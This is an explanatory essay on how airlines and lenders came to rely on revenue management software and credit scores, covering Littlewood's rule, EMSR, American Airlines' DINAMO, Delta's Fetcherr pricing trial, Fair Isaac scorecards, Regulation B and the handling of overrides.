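# How firms came to defer to opaque optimizers in revenue management and credit

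## What a revenue management system and a credit score decide

Revenue management means setting prices, or the number of units sold at each price, for capacity that expires. An airline seat is worthless once the plane has left, as is a hotel room once the night has passed or an apartment for a month it stood empty. Credit scoring means ranking borrowers by a number that reflects how likely they are to repay. Airlines began handing seat allocation to software in the 1980s, and hotels and landlords followed. *Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992) describes the best-known early case. Over several decades, lenders moved from the judgment of loan officers to statistical scores, many of them developed by Fair Isaac, the firm the FICO score is named after. In both trades, people who had once made the decisions came to supervise a model, and often to accept its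 output without being able to follow how it was produced. Firms now face a similar choice about much more capable AI systems, which is one reason to study how the earlier handovers went.

The arithmetic at the core of both systems is short.

### Seats

An airline sells the same economy seat at several fares. It sorts bookings into fare classes, each with its own price and conditions, such as a requirement to buy two or three weeks ahead, and limits how many seats each class may use. In the early 1970s BOAC, a forerunner of British Airways, offered cheap seats to passengers who booked at least 21 days before departure, and had to decide how many seats to hold back for late bookers. *Revenue Management* (McGill and van Ryzin, 1999) describes the dilemma: if the airline held back too few, it would turn away people willing to pay full fare, and if it held back too many, it would fly with empty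 seats. No fixed share of the cabin was right for every flight, because booking patterns varied with the route, the season, the day of the week and many other factors.

In 1972, Ken Littlewood of BOAC proposed a rule for deciding how many seats to keep back from discount sale for later customers who pay more. He wanted to maximize the revenue from a flight rather than the number of passengers on it. The number of seats kept back is known as the protection level, and the rule is now called Littlewood's rule. He presented it in a conference paper that a journal later reprinted as *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* (2005).

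It works one seat at a time. Suppose the airline has already held back some seats and is considering one more, the *y*th. Selling that seat at the discount fare brings in the discount fare for certain. Holding it brings in the full fare, but only if at least *y* full-fare customers turn up. So the airline goes on adding seats to the reserve until

chance that full-fare demand reaches *y* = discount fare ÷ full fare.

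*Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) derives the same condition for premium-cabin seats by writing out expected revenue and calculating how much one more protected seat adds.

Suppose the full fare is $400, the discount fare is $150, and forecast full-fare demand is normally distributed with a mean of 60 passengers and a standard deviation of 20. The 60th protected seat has an even chance of selling at full fare, so it is worth $200 on average, more than the $150 on offer today. The 66th is worth about $153 and the 67th about $145, so the airline should protect 66 seats. *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management* (2019) gives the general formula for normal demand, which is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The ratio of the discount fare to the full fare determines the multiple. Here the ratio is 0.375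 and the multiple is 0.319, so the formula gives 60 + 0.319 × 20, or about 66.4.

Protecting 66 seats on a 150-seat aircraft leaves 84 for discount sale. If discount customers could fill the plane, selling to whoever comes first earns $22,500, while protecting 66 seats earns about $34,500 on average. An airline can get most of that gain by protecting roughly the right number. Protecting 60 seats would earn only about $160 less per flight than the optimum, although protecting 100 would earn about $3,000 less.

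A bad forecast can do more harm than a slightly wrong protection level. Every passenger added to the forecast average adds one protected seat, even if true demand is no higher. If the forecast is 60 and true average demand is 40, the airline in the example loses about $1,200 a flight even though it applies the rule perfectly.

Littlewood's rule is exact only under conditions that real airlines do not meet. McGill and van Ryzin list six assumptions behind most of the early work: classes book one after another, the cheapest class books first, demand in each class is independent of demand in the others, nobody cancels or fails to show up, nobody books for a group, and nobody connects to a second flight. Simulations suggested that the rule is robust to modest departures from the cheapest-first assumption, and researchers still use it as the reference case. *Online Selection with Disappearing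 Types* (2026), for example, constructs protection levels for customers who arrive in any order and checks that they reduce to Littlewood's when there are two classes.

Airlines have more than two fares, so in 1987 Peter Belobaba extended Littlewood's rule to many classes with a method called expected marginal seat revenue, or EMSR. To decide how many seats to protect from a given class, the most widely used version treats all the more expensive classes as one class with an average fare, then applies Littlewood's rule. If the example also has a $250 class, with demand averaging 40 and a standard deviation of 15, the two more expensive classes have a combined average demand of 100, a standard deviation of 25 and an average fare of $340. The method then protects about 104 seats from the $150 class and about 54 from the $250 class, so the airline will sell at most 46 seats at $150, and at most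 96 at $250 or less. The method is an approximation. According to McGill and van Ryzin, it does well with typical airline demand, though the original EMSR method can do arbitrarily badly with some other patterns of demand.

The EMSR heuristic is still in use. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) draws on the internal data and pricing code of a large US airline. One department there chooses the menu of fares and another forecasts demand. A heuristic, identified as EMSR in the version published in 2024, then divides the remaining seats among those fares. The software never sets a price, but when it closes the $150 class and the next fare is $250, a traveller sees the price rise.

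Some newer systems compute prices directly. Their central quantity is the bid price, which *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (Eren, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines as the future revenue an airline expects to lose by using a seat now. For a trip with a connection, the system adds up the bid prices of the separate flights. An airline with fixed fares accepts the booking if the fare covers the total, while one with continuous pricing uses the total to help set the price.

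### Loans

A lender deciding whether to grant a loan can use a scorecard to estimate how risky the applicant is compared with others, which is a narrower question. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter for bank examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, explains how scorecards are built, in text that dates from 2007. Modelers take a sample of past accounts, normally with at least 1,000 that went well and 1,000 that went badly, which might mean a payment was 90 days late. They look for the facts that best separate the two groups, such as past repayment, current debts and time at the present address. Each possible answer is assigned points, and the applicant's score is the sum.

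The points correspond to the odds that a borrower will repay. Odds of 30 to 1 mean that thirty borrowers repay for every one who defaults. Thomas explains in *Consumer Credit Modelling* that in logistic regression, the most common method, the modeler fits a weighted sum of the applicant's characteristics to the logarithm of the odds. Adding to the logarithm multiplies the odds, so a given number of points always multiplies the odds by the same factor.

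Suppose a lender sets its scale so that 600 points means odds of 30 to 1 and every 20 points doubles the odds. Then 620 means 60 to 1, and 580 means 15 to 1. If homeowners have one and a half times the odds of otherwise similar renters, owning a home is worth about 12 points.

The scale of a credit score is a convention. MathWorks' documentation for *formatpoints* gives an example in which 500 points means odds of 2 to 1 and every additional 50 points doubles the odds. Modelers can also fit a new score to an old scale, and *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025) proposes a way to do this for machine-learning models. A lender could then replace its model without changing its cut-offs.

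The cut-off is the score below which the lender refuses an application or sends it for review. If a good loan earns $100 and a default costs $4,000, the lender breaks even when 40 borrowers repay for each one who defaults. On this scale, a score of 600 means odds of 30 to 1. Odds of 40 to 1 are a third better, which is worth 8.3 points, so the cut-off should be about 608.

| Score | Odds of repayment | Borrowers who default | Result on 1,000 loans |
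|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 15 to 1 | 6.3% | loss of $156,000 |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 3.2% | loss of $32,000 |
| 608 | about 40 to 1 | 2.5% | roughly zero |
| 620 | 60 to 1 | 1.6% | profit of $33,000 |
| 640 | 120 to 1 | 0.8% | profit of $66,000 |

The right cut-off depends on the odds at each score. Most scores do little more than rank people, as the FDIC chapter stresses. The same score can go with different odds at different banks, so a lender has to use its own experience to convert scores into default rates. If a recession halved the odds at every score, the ranking would be as good as before, but the right cut-off would rise by 20 points to 628. A lender that checked only whether high scorers still did better than low scorers would not notice that its cut-off had become too low.

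Lenders do not necessarily calculate the cut-off. Thomas writes that they choose it subjectively, or from evidence such as the share of applicants they would accept.

A well-chosen cut-off mostly turns away people who would have repaid. Calvin Bradford, a fair-lending consultant, gave a deliberately extreme example in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003). Out of 100,000 applicants, 3,000 will default, and all of them are among the 30,000 who score below 620. A lender that refuses everyone below 620 avoids every default but also rejects 27,000 good borrowers. If a default costs 40 times the profit on a good loan, this policy is still the profitable one, because the 3,000 defaults would lose far more than the 27,000 good loans would earn. If a default cost only five times that profit, the lender would do better to accept all 30,000. Bradford was concerned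 about who gets refused. All 10,000 minority applicants in the example score below 620, so the lender refuses 9,000 of them who would have repaid. Bradford thought the cut-offs in ordinary mortgage lending were close to this pattern.

### Predicting and optimizing

A credit score is only a prediction. A lender turns it into a decision by applying a cut-off, which reflects a judgment about what the firm stands to gain and lose. The lender in the table should refuse an applicant who scores 600, but a lender whose defaults cost 20 times its profit on a good loan has a break-even score of 588 and should accept the same applicant.

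Eren and colleagues describe conventional revenue management software as working in two steps. It forecasts demand, then optimizes by calculating which prices or seat limits will earn the most if the forecast is right. This makes it an optimizer in the plain sense of software that computes the choice scoring highest on a set objective. A credit score is an optimizer only loosely, and only together with its approval rule, because managers traditionally performed the second step themselves. The gap has narrowed. Thomas describes lenders who wanted to choose credit limits and interest rates to maximize profit from each customer, rather than just forecast default, and the FDIC chapter describes account-management software that compares the possible outcomes of several actions and picks the best.

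The distinction between predicting and deciding also matters in law. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for lenders, who decide on the loans. But in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under EU data protection law if the lender draws strongly on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, the court relied on the German court's account of what happened in practice, which was that the bank refused the loan in almost every case when the score was too low.

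### Four steps of delegation

How much a model matters therefore depends on what the firm does with its output. There are four steps on the way from a person's decision to the software's:

1. Advice. A person makes the decision and treats the output as one consideration among several.
2. A default that can be changed. The recommendation stands unless the person reviewing it departs from it. Such a departure is an override.
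3. Auto-accept within limits. Recommendations inside set bounds take effect without anyone approving them, and the rest go to a person.
4. Full automation. Every recommendation takes effect, and people set up the system and monitor it.

Lending has examples of all four. The FDIC chapter describes scores as primarily a way to inform management, which is advice. In other cases the score normally decides, but staff can override it. Bankers call it a low-side override when staff grant a loan the score would have ruled out, and a high-side override when they refuse one it would have allowed. Some banks send only applicants whose scores fall within a band around the cut-off to a person, and decide the rest automatically. Others lend on the score alone, which the FDIC believes makes it riskier to leave a model untested.

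A firm's own description does not always show which step the firm is on. Freddie Mac, the US company that buys mortgages from lenders, said in the San Francisco Fed's overview that its automated underwriting system "does not deny a mortgage application". The lender could still make a riskier loan, but the system requested more documents, and Freddie Mac required the lender either to share some of the risk or to pay extra fees.

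A firm can also be on different steps for different parts of the same decision. McGill and van Ryzin cite a report that a large reservations system had to handle 5,000 transactions a second at peak times, too many for people to review or even for the optimizer to assess one by one. The software therefore computes the seat limits in advance, and the reservations system only looks up whether a class is open. A traveller's request for a seat is thus handled fully automatically. But analysts at the airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied adjust the demand forecasts that the software uses to calculate those limits, so the same airline is still on the second step for forecasting.

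## Why airlines handed seat allocation to software

American Airlines handed seat allocation to software because its own pricing had created more decisions than its staff could make. The fullest account is *Marketplace Engineers at Work* (2024) by Guillaume Yon, a historian of economics who interviewed 50 of the engineers and scientists who built such systems at American and other airlines. The interviews are valuable because much of what these people knew never reached the scientific literature, but they were recalling their own success some 40 years later.

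### Discount fares with conditions

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled fares and routes in the United States, and American Airlines planes regularly took off with half their coach seats empty. American had begun selling Super Saver discount fares in April 1977, and deregulation let it take discounting much further. Its marketing department wanted to fill the empty seats with people who would fly only if fares were low, such as families on holiday and students going home.

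Business travellers sat in the same cabin and could have bought the cheap seats too, so American attached conditions that they would find hard to meet. Its Ultimate Super Saver fare, launched in 1985, required passengers to book at least 30 days ahead, buy a round trip, stay over a Saturday night and accept a steep cancellation fee. Business travellers tended to book late and wanted to be home at the weekend, so they went on paying more.

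The gap between full and discount fares widened. The Los Angeles Times' *New Corporate Pricing Tool Could Be Costly to Consumers* (1991) gives figures from Aeronomics, a consultancy. Adjusted for inflation, the average full fare rose from 13.6 cents a mile in 1978 to 21.3 cents in 1990, while the average discount fare fell from 9 cents to 7.4. The full fare went from one and a half times the discount fare to nearly three times, so selling a discount passenger a seat that a full-fare passenger would have bought lost the airline more money. With full-fare demand averaging 60 and a standard deviation of 20, as in the earlier example, Littlewood's rule would protect 51 seats at the 1978 fares and 67 at the 1990 fares.

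The conditions determined who could buy a cheap seat, but American still had to decide how many to sell. It hired hundreds of analysts, who each managed a group of flights and set the first limits when a flight opened for booking, a year before departure. By the mid-1980s every flight had at least three coach fares as well as first class.

### Passengers who connect

American had also reorganized its network around hubs, airports where passengers change planes. This made the analysts' job much harder.

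Suppose one seat is left on a flight from Los Angeles to Dallas. A full-fare passenger going only to Dallas would pay $240. A discount passenger going on to Miami would pay $300 for the whole trip. An analyst who looks only at the Los Angeles–Dallas flight will keep the seat for the full-fare passenger. If the Dallas–Miami flight would otherwise leave with empty seats, that decision costs American Airlines $60.

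If the Miami flight is filling up, the local passenger can be worth more than the connecting one. Suppose another customer would pay $200 for the seat to Miami. The connecting passenger pays $300, but American loses that $200 sale and gains only $100, less than the local passenger would bring in. The two passengers are worth the same if the seat to Miami has a 30% chance of selling to someone else.

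This assumes the full-fare passenger is certain to appear. If the chance is only 70%, holding the seat is worth $168, and American should take the connecting passenger unless the seat to Miami has more than a 66% chance of selling to someone else.

To choose well, an analyst needed to know both fares, how likely each passenger was to turn up, and how full both flights would be. Demand for seats to Miami also depended on people reaching Dallas from every other city, and those passengers' value to American depended on how full their first flights were. Passengers in Dallas could connect to more than 30 flights. If a flight into Dallas has three coach fares to Dallas and three to each of 30 places beyond it, 93 fares compete for its seats. If 30 flights arrive and 30 leave, there are 960 possible journeys and 2,880 coach fares, and the best limit for any one fare depends on the others.

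Around 1982 or 1983, American's management asked its operations research department, which applied mathematics to business decisions, to automate seat allocation. Yon thinks people could not have done it efficiently at that scale. The case for automation was thus based on volume and the links between flights, and did not require anyone to believe that software could judge a single flight better than an experienced analyst. Researchers later examined that separate question by studying analysts' adjustments.

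### How DINAMO worked

American named its system DINAMO, for dynamic inventory and maintenance optimizer. Yon dates its full operation to 1988, while *Marketplace Engineering*, a conference abstract that draws on the same interviews, gives 1986 as the year American turned it on.

Smith and colleagues, whom Yon describes as its three main inventors, split the problem into parts small enough to solve: how far to overbook each flight, how many seats to sell at a discount, and how to choose between local and connecting passengers. They then combined the answers to set the final limits.

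Overbooking was the oldest of these problems. *History of OR/MS at American Airlines*, from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, describes how Marvin Rothstein joined American in 1960 and found that some executives denied the airline deliberately overbooked, while others knew it was normal practice throughout the industry. Rothstein gathered evidence that the practice was real, and in 1967 he and A. W. Stone presented a model for choosing the level of overbooking that would bring in the most revenue. American was using mathematics on this part of the problem about 20 years before DINAMO.

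The engineers built DINAMO around SABRE, American's reservation system, which travel agents reached through terminals in their offices. SABRE recorded how many seats American had sold in each fare class on each flight. According to Yon, the engineers did not start from an economist's model of ideal prices. They started from what SABRE could record and control, and from how much their computers could calculate. The system they arrived at worked roughly like this:

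1. Group the fares. For each flight, DINAMO put local and connecting fares into a limited number of "virtual buckets" according to their value. In the example, the top bucket on the Los Angeles–Dallas flight might hold all fares of $280 or more, including the $300 discount fare to Miami. The $240 full fare to Dallas would go in the next bucket, and a $100 discount fare to Dallas in the lowest.
2. Forecast demand. A statistical model used past bookings from SABRE to estimate how many customers each bucket would attract. It combined the probability of those bookings with the bucket's average price to give expected revenue.
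3. Allocate the seats. The optimizer divided the seats among the buckets, weighing a sale now against a possible better sale later, as Littlewood's rule does. The full calculation was too heavy for the computers of the time, so the engineers invented shortcuts.
4. Answer requests. When a travel agent asked for a fare, SABRE checked whether its bucket still had seats. A connecting trip needed an open bucket on both flights.

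The whole system depended on this grouping, known as virtual nesting, which Yon calls a "hack". "Nesting" means that any seat open to a low-value bucket is also open to the ones above it, so the airline never turns away a valuable passenger while still accepting a less valuable one. Closing the discount class from Los Angeles to Dallas would otherwise have shut out the $300 passenger along with the $100 one, but virtual buckets let American refuse the $100 fare and keep selling the $300 fare.

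Ranking fares by total price works well as long as the second flight has room. When both flights are nearly full, it overrates connecting passengers, because each of them takes two seats. An airline can correct for this by subtracting the bid price of the second seat before it assigns the fare to a bucket. If the bid price of a seat to Miami is $200, a passenger paying $300 for both flights counts for only $100 on the flight to Dallas and drops to the lowest bucket.

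People still created fares and decided what conditions to attach to them, but DINAMO took over setting the seat limits, which analysts had been struggling to do by hand. The analysts' influence shifted towards the inputs to the calculation, such as the forecast adjustments that Hortaçsu and colleagues describe.

### American's estimate of the benefit

Smith and colleagues report that American Airlines estimated the benefit of revenue management at $1.4 billion over three years and expected more than $500 million a year after that. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, Robert Crandall, who ran the airline, considered it the most important technical development in transport management since deregulation.

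An airline cannot observe what it would have earned without seat limits, so it has to calculate that figure and compare it with what it did earn. American Airlines Decision Technologies, the group Smith and colleagues worked for, had developed a "revenue opportunity model" for such comparisons. Such a model normally calculates what a departed flight would have earned if the airline had sold seats to whoever came first, and what it would have earned if the airline had known demand in advance. The difference is the most that seat limits could have added, and the airline measures how much of that amount it earned.

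In the earlier example of a 150-seat aircraft, selling to whoever came first would earn $22,500. Protecting 66 seats earns about $34,500, and perfect knowledge of demand would earn $37,500 on average. Protecting seats therefore adds about $12,000, or 80% of the possible $15,000 gain.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that discount customers would have filled the whole plane. If only 100 of them had wanted seats, selling to whoever came first would have earned about $33,400, and the same limits would have added only about $1,000. Airlines have to estimate this demand because they do not see everyone they turn away after closing a fare. (This missing data also contributes to the spiral-down effect, in which airlines forecast demand from sales that their own limits held down.) A large published benefit can therefore depend heavily on the assumed baseline.

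The people who reported the estimate also had a commercial interest in revenue management. According to INFORMS, their group grew from 13 people in 1982 to about 700 in 1992, and by then it was serving outside clients. Early clients included Qantas, Amtrak and the French railways, and the group also brought its revenue management technology to hotels, car rental firms and cruise lines. Thomas Cook, who led the group, wrote in 1989 that an effective system could add 5 to 7% to revenue.

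The gain was still real. There was a gap between discount and full fares, and when a flight is going to fill up, even a rough limit on discount sales is better than none. But the $1.4 billion figure is best read as an interested party's calculation. Some of the money probably came from passengers whom American won from its rivals, so the industry would not gain in proportion if every airline used the same methods.

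### People Express

People Express, a low-fare airline that started flying in 1981, is often cited as proof of what happened to companies without revenue management. The main evidence comes from its chief executive, Donald Burr. In remarks quoted in the MIT lecture, he said the company had always been profitable "until American came at us with Ultimate Super Savers", and then began losing $50 million a month.

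DINAMO cannot fully explain the collapse of People Express, because the airline was gone before the system was fully operational. American launched the Ultimate Super Saver in 1985. People Express agreed to sell itself to Texas Air in 1986 and was absorbed into Continental early in 1987. Burr blamed a fare, and the analysts who decided how many seats to sell at that fare were still doing much of the work by hand.

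The practice of revenue management probably hurt People Express, but the optimizer that later made the practice famous came too late to be the cause. American could afford to match very low prices only because it limited how many seats it sold at them and kept the rest for people who would pay more. It had been building up its forecasting and seat controls for years. If it had offered the Ultimate Super Saver to everyone, it would have lost its business revenue. People Express, which charged low fares across the board, had no comparable group of high-paying passengers to subsidize a price war.

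People Express had other problems. It had expanded extremely fast, and in 1985 it bought Frontier Airlines, which was losing money. Burr had an obvious reason to blame a competitor's fares more than his own decisions. The Los Angeles Times column adds that industry experts thought Pan American, which collapsed in 1991, never had a good revenue management program either. This may suggest that the software mattered, but Pan American had been in financial trouble for years, and nobody can tell from two failed airlines how much difference the software would have made.

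### Delta and Fetcherr

Yon finds DINAMO's underlying logic still in use, at least at the largest network airlines. Delta Air Lines is now testing software that would also set the fares, which DINAMO left to people. According to Leff (2026), in *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs And Set A Different Ticket*, Glen Hauenstein, then Delta's president, told investors in November 2024 that the airline wanted to merge setting fares and controlling seats, traditionally done by separate groups, into "offer management". Software would generate one price for a particular request at a particular moment.

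Delta's supplier is Fetcherr, an Israeli company founded in 2019. At the November 2024 event, Hauenstein said about 1% of Delta's network was "currently being priced by the Fetcherr team", according to PaxEx.Aero. By July 2025 Fetcherr was pricing about 3% of the domestic network, with a goal of 20% by the end of the year, according to One Mile at a Time's *Delta Using AI For Pricing Tickets, To Manipulate Market, Increase Profits*. Hauenstein called this "a heavy testing phase" and did not want to rush and risk "unwanted answers", according to AirlineGeeks' *Delta Expanding Use of AI to Set Ticket Prices*.

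Those seem to be the latest public figures. Novak (2026), in *Delta Air Lines Sued Over Alleged AI Surveillance Pricing*, still cited the 3% in December 2026, and it is unclear whether Delta reached 20%. It is also unclear what the percentages measure, because Novak refers to 3% of flights, while Ivanova (2025), in *Delta moves toward eliminating set prices in favor of AI that determines*, refers to 3% of fares.

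The 20% goal alarmed Democratic senators Mark Warner, Ruben Gallego and Richard Blumenthal, who warned in a July 2025 letter that Delta's plans would probably raise fares up to each passenger's "pain point" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). They objected that customers couldn't know what data the airline and Fetcherr would collect or how they would train the algorithm. They also asked whether the 20% referred to advertised fares, purchased fares or routes.

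Delta (2025) replied ten days later in a letter by Peter Carter, its chief external affairs officer. Carter denied that Delta had ever used, was testing or planned to use personal data to set prices for individuals. He wrote that Fetcherr's tool uses aggregated data to forecast demand on particular routes and flights, that it recommends raising or lowering prices, and that analysts "oversee and fine-tune" the recommendations. His case for the tool resembles American's in the 1980s. Delta has tens of millions of fares on sale at any time, he argued, and software can respond to the market faster and on a larger scale, which would let analysts concentrate on "high-priority tasks".

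Leff, who writes about the airline industry, accepts that Delta does not currently feed personal data into Fetcherr's system, but thinks Carter avoided the question of where Delta is heading. Hauenstein had told investors that Delta would make an offer "to you, the individual". Leff does not assume that personal pricing would hurt passengers, since a rival airline could undercut a high price and some travellers would get lower ones. Rivals provide less protection on routes with little competition.

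The dispute over personal data has since moved to regulators and the courts. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Delta and eight other companies to explain whether and how they use such data to set prices. Airways' *FTC Demands Pricing Data From Delta, United and JetBlue* notes that the inquiry does not establish that any airline broke the law. In December, Novak reports, eight plaintiffs filed a proposed class action in Georgia. They allege that Delta passes customer data to Fetcherr and to Sabre, the company that grew out of American's reservation system, and that the two firms' AI systems make automated decisions about what people pay. Delta repeated its denial.

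A second letter from Congress, sent in November 2025, dealt more directly with who makes the decisions. In it, 24 House members asked Delta whether it accepts Fetcherr's recommendations by default, whether it adopts any of them automatically, and whether its analysts' jobs have changed (Office of Rep. Chuy García, 2025). Carter had described a tool that supports analysts, whereas Hauenstein had spoken of Fetcherr pricing part of the network, which sounds closer to automatic acceptance. The same system could fit both descriptions if analysts supervise a very large number of fares and change hardly any of them. Carter gave no figure for how many they change.

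## Why lenders replaced judgment with scores

Airlines turned to software because their staff could not keep up with the number of decisions. Lenders were under less pressure because their loan officers were coping, and most banks ignored credit scoring for more than a decade after it went on sale. Scores did turn out to predict repayment, but lower costs, anti-discrimination law and the needs of the companies that buy mortgages also led lenders to adopt them and, later, to become wary of letting staff depart from a score.

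### Lending by judgment

Before scoring, a loan officer read the application, asked around if necessary, and formed a view. According to a history of mortgage underwriting from Duke University, underwriters, who decide whether a loan is too risky, looked at "three Cs": credit (whether the applicant had repaid earlier debts), capacity (whether they could afford this one) and collateral (whether the house was worth enough to cover it). They weighed a file's strengths against its weaknesses without following a fixed procedure. Freddie Mac's underwriters were still working through paper files in 1985.

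The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes the drawbacks of relying on loan officers' judgment. Officers differed in their experience and their views of risk, so the same firm could treat similar applicants differently, and managers found this hard to control. Reading every file by hand was also slow and therefore expensive.

Many lenders gave their officers a list of "knock-out" rules, and an applicant had to pass every one. Fishelson-Holstine (2004), in *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations*, points out that a strength in one area could not make up for a weakness in another. Five unrelated rules that each pass 90% of applicants would together pass only 59%. Officers also tended to count the same fact twice, for example by marking down a young applicant both for a short time in the job and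 for not owning a home.

Fishelson-Holstine, a vice president at Fair Isaac, was describing what the company's product replaced. The rules were probably less rigid in practice. The economist Stanley Longhofer wrote in the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003) that mortgage lenders approved many applicants who fell short of their stated requirements. That flexibility helped some good borrowers, but it also left room for bias.

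There was evidence of racial bias in lending. Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee, a coalition of community groups, described tests in which fair housing councils sent customers into California banks. In those tests, staff were less likely to give customers of color a loan application, encourage them to speak to someone or tell them things that could strengthen their case. The best-known study, by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston in the early 1990s, found that lenders refused black and Hispanic mortgage applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances, though other economists disputed the result.

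A score could not have solved all of this, because the California tests concerned how staff treated people before any loan decision, and a score does not help a customer who never receives an application. Written rules could discriminate too. In the 1930s the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, told appraisers to assign lower values to homes in minority neighborhoods, a practice that stayed legal until 1968.

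### Fair Isaac's scorecards

Bill Fair, an engineer, and Earl Isaac, a mathematician, founded their company in California in 1956 with about $2,400. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) tells its history from interviews with people who worked there. The founders wrote to 50 of the country's largest consumer lenders to explain credit scoring, and only American Investment, a finance company based in St. Louis, replied. Fair Isaac delivered its first scorecards in 1958, and by 1960 it had a system for all 800 of American Investment's offices.

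The scorecard was a printed card. A clerk asked the applicant each question, looked up the answer on the card and wrote down the points, then added them up. The clerks had no calculators and would have had trouble multiplying, so Fair Isaac chose a statistical method that needed only addition. The points system that lenders still use is partly a result of those limits.

Producing a scorecard took a lot of labor. Analysts visited loan offices in shopping centers and photographed customer files page by page. Women working from home for a few cents a file then turned the handwritten records into codes for punch cards. The analysts also had to decide what counted as a bad account. It could be one missed payment, two in a year or three months without a payment, and lenders' policies differed. A scorecard cost about $32,000 to develop, and Fair Isaac considered it valid only for the lender whose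 records it came from.

According to Fishelson-Holstine, the early projects cut delinquencies by up to 20 to 30% at the same volume of lending, or let a lender increase its lending by the same percentage without raising its delinquency rate. These are the seller's figures, but a scorecard could be worth buying even if it achieved less. If a lender had 500 bad loans a year and each cost it $320, avoiding 20% of them would save $32,000 in a year. If the scorecard avoided only 5%, each bad loan would have to cost $1,280 for the lender to save the same amount.

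Lenders could also save on credit reports, which cost $2 or $3 each. Fair Isaac designed its scorecards so that some applicants could reach a passing score before the lender bought a report. A lender recovered the price of its scorecard once it had avoided buying between 11,000 and 16,000 reports.

Akos Rona-Tas, in *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination*, describes how large stores such as Macy's and Bloomingdale's took up scoring in the 1960s. They had already computerized their customer records, and their customers wanted quick answers. Banks were more reluctant because lenders wanted to keep their discretion. In 1974 an industry representative told Congress that formal criteria would make lending rigid, and that granting a loan might then look "mandated rather than voluntary".

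Credit cards made case-by-case judgment expensive. A card loan is small, and the lender pays to review the applicants it refuses as well as those it accepts, so a long investigation can use up the profit. Scoring made each additional application cheap to process. By the end of the 1970s, according to Fishelson-Holstine, 60% of the largest US banks and 70% of finance companies used scoring for at least one type of credit.

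Rona-Tas adds that scoring gave managers more control over their staff. Managers could replace skilled loan officers with cheaper clerks and change the whole firm's risk by moving the cut-off score. If loans went bad, they could say they had followed standard practice. Advocates of scoring also argued that loan officers were too cautious, because their bosses examined the loans that failed but not the good applicants the officers had turned away.

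### Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance in 1976, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and the CFPB took them over in 2011.

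Regulation B divides lending into two kinds. The first relies on a scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The definition published by the CFPB sets four conditions:

1. The developer must base the system on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
2. Its purpose must be to judge creditworthiness in the lender's legitimate business interests, such as keeping bad debts down.
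3. The developer must build and validate it with accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it if it stops predicting well.

A lender may buy such a system from another firm, but once the lender has enough loans of its own, it must validate the system on them. Any other way of assessing applicants counts as "judgmental", even if it is careful.

The direct legal benefit of qualifying is small. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* lets a qualifying system use age as a predictor, as long as age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. A lender using judgment may consider age only to assess something else about the applicant, such as whether someone close to retirement will have enough income to repay.

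More importantly, scoring made it easier for lenders to answer accusations of bias. The official commentary on the definition states that scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively and so avoid "disparate treatment", or treating similar people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. It adds that disparate treatment could occur if a lender combines a score with individual discretion. A lender reading this would conclude that the legal risk came from adding staff judgment to the score.

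According to the same commentary, applicants could still challenge a neutral factor under the "effects test" if it disadvantaged a protected group without sufficient business justification. Rona-Tas therefore goes too far in writing that the regulation made banks that used scoring "litigation-proof". According to the Federal Reserve's 2007 report, a statistically sound model would probably have sufficient business justification. Such a model could still cause avoidable harm if another model would have served the lender as well with less effect on the group, or if a factor predicted repayment mainly because it stood in for group membership.

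Bill Fair told a congressional hearing in 1979 that lenders should be free to use any variable that improved a model, including race and religion. The law did not allow this, and Congress did not accept that better prediction justified it.

The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in a rule published in April 2026, on the ground that the act does not authorize claims based on that test. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers are challenging the change in court, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Mortgage lenders can still face similar claims under the Fair Housing Act. But if the rule survives, other lenders will face less legal risk than before for following a score, and the same risk as before for letting staff depart from it unevenly.

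### Why overrides needed an explanation

By 2003 the Federal Reserve's committee on credit scoring was asking lenders and researchers how to minimize overrides. It suggested that frequent overrides were a sign of a mismatch between the score and the lender's policies, and warned that inconsistent overrides could amount to illegal discrimination. Dan Immergluck, a contributor to the San Francisco Fed collection, cited Deposit Guaranty, a lender he said had favored non-minority applicants in its overrides.

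The contributors recommended close supervision of overrides. Stein wanted lenders to write clear rules for them, record the reasons for each one, leave the decision to a few senior people, and later examine every loan that had gone through a second review. A committee at Fifth Third Bank met weekly to review every mortgage the bank had refused to a minority applicant. Michael LaCour-Little of Wells Fargo thought a high override rate might mean the score needed rebuilding. According to Fishelson-Holstine, bank examiners compared a bank's override rate with its policy and with earlier periods, and often treated frequent overrides as a warning sign.

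These were reasonable precautions against bias, but they made it easier to follow the score than to depart from it. An officer could accept the score without explanation, but lending to an applicant below the cut-off meant writing a justification, persuading someone senior and expecting an auditor to look at the file. An hour or two of senior staff time could easily cost more than the $100 that a good loan earns in the earlier example.

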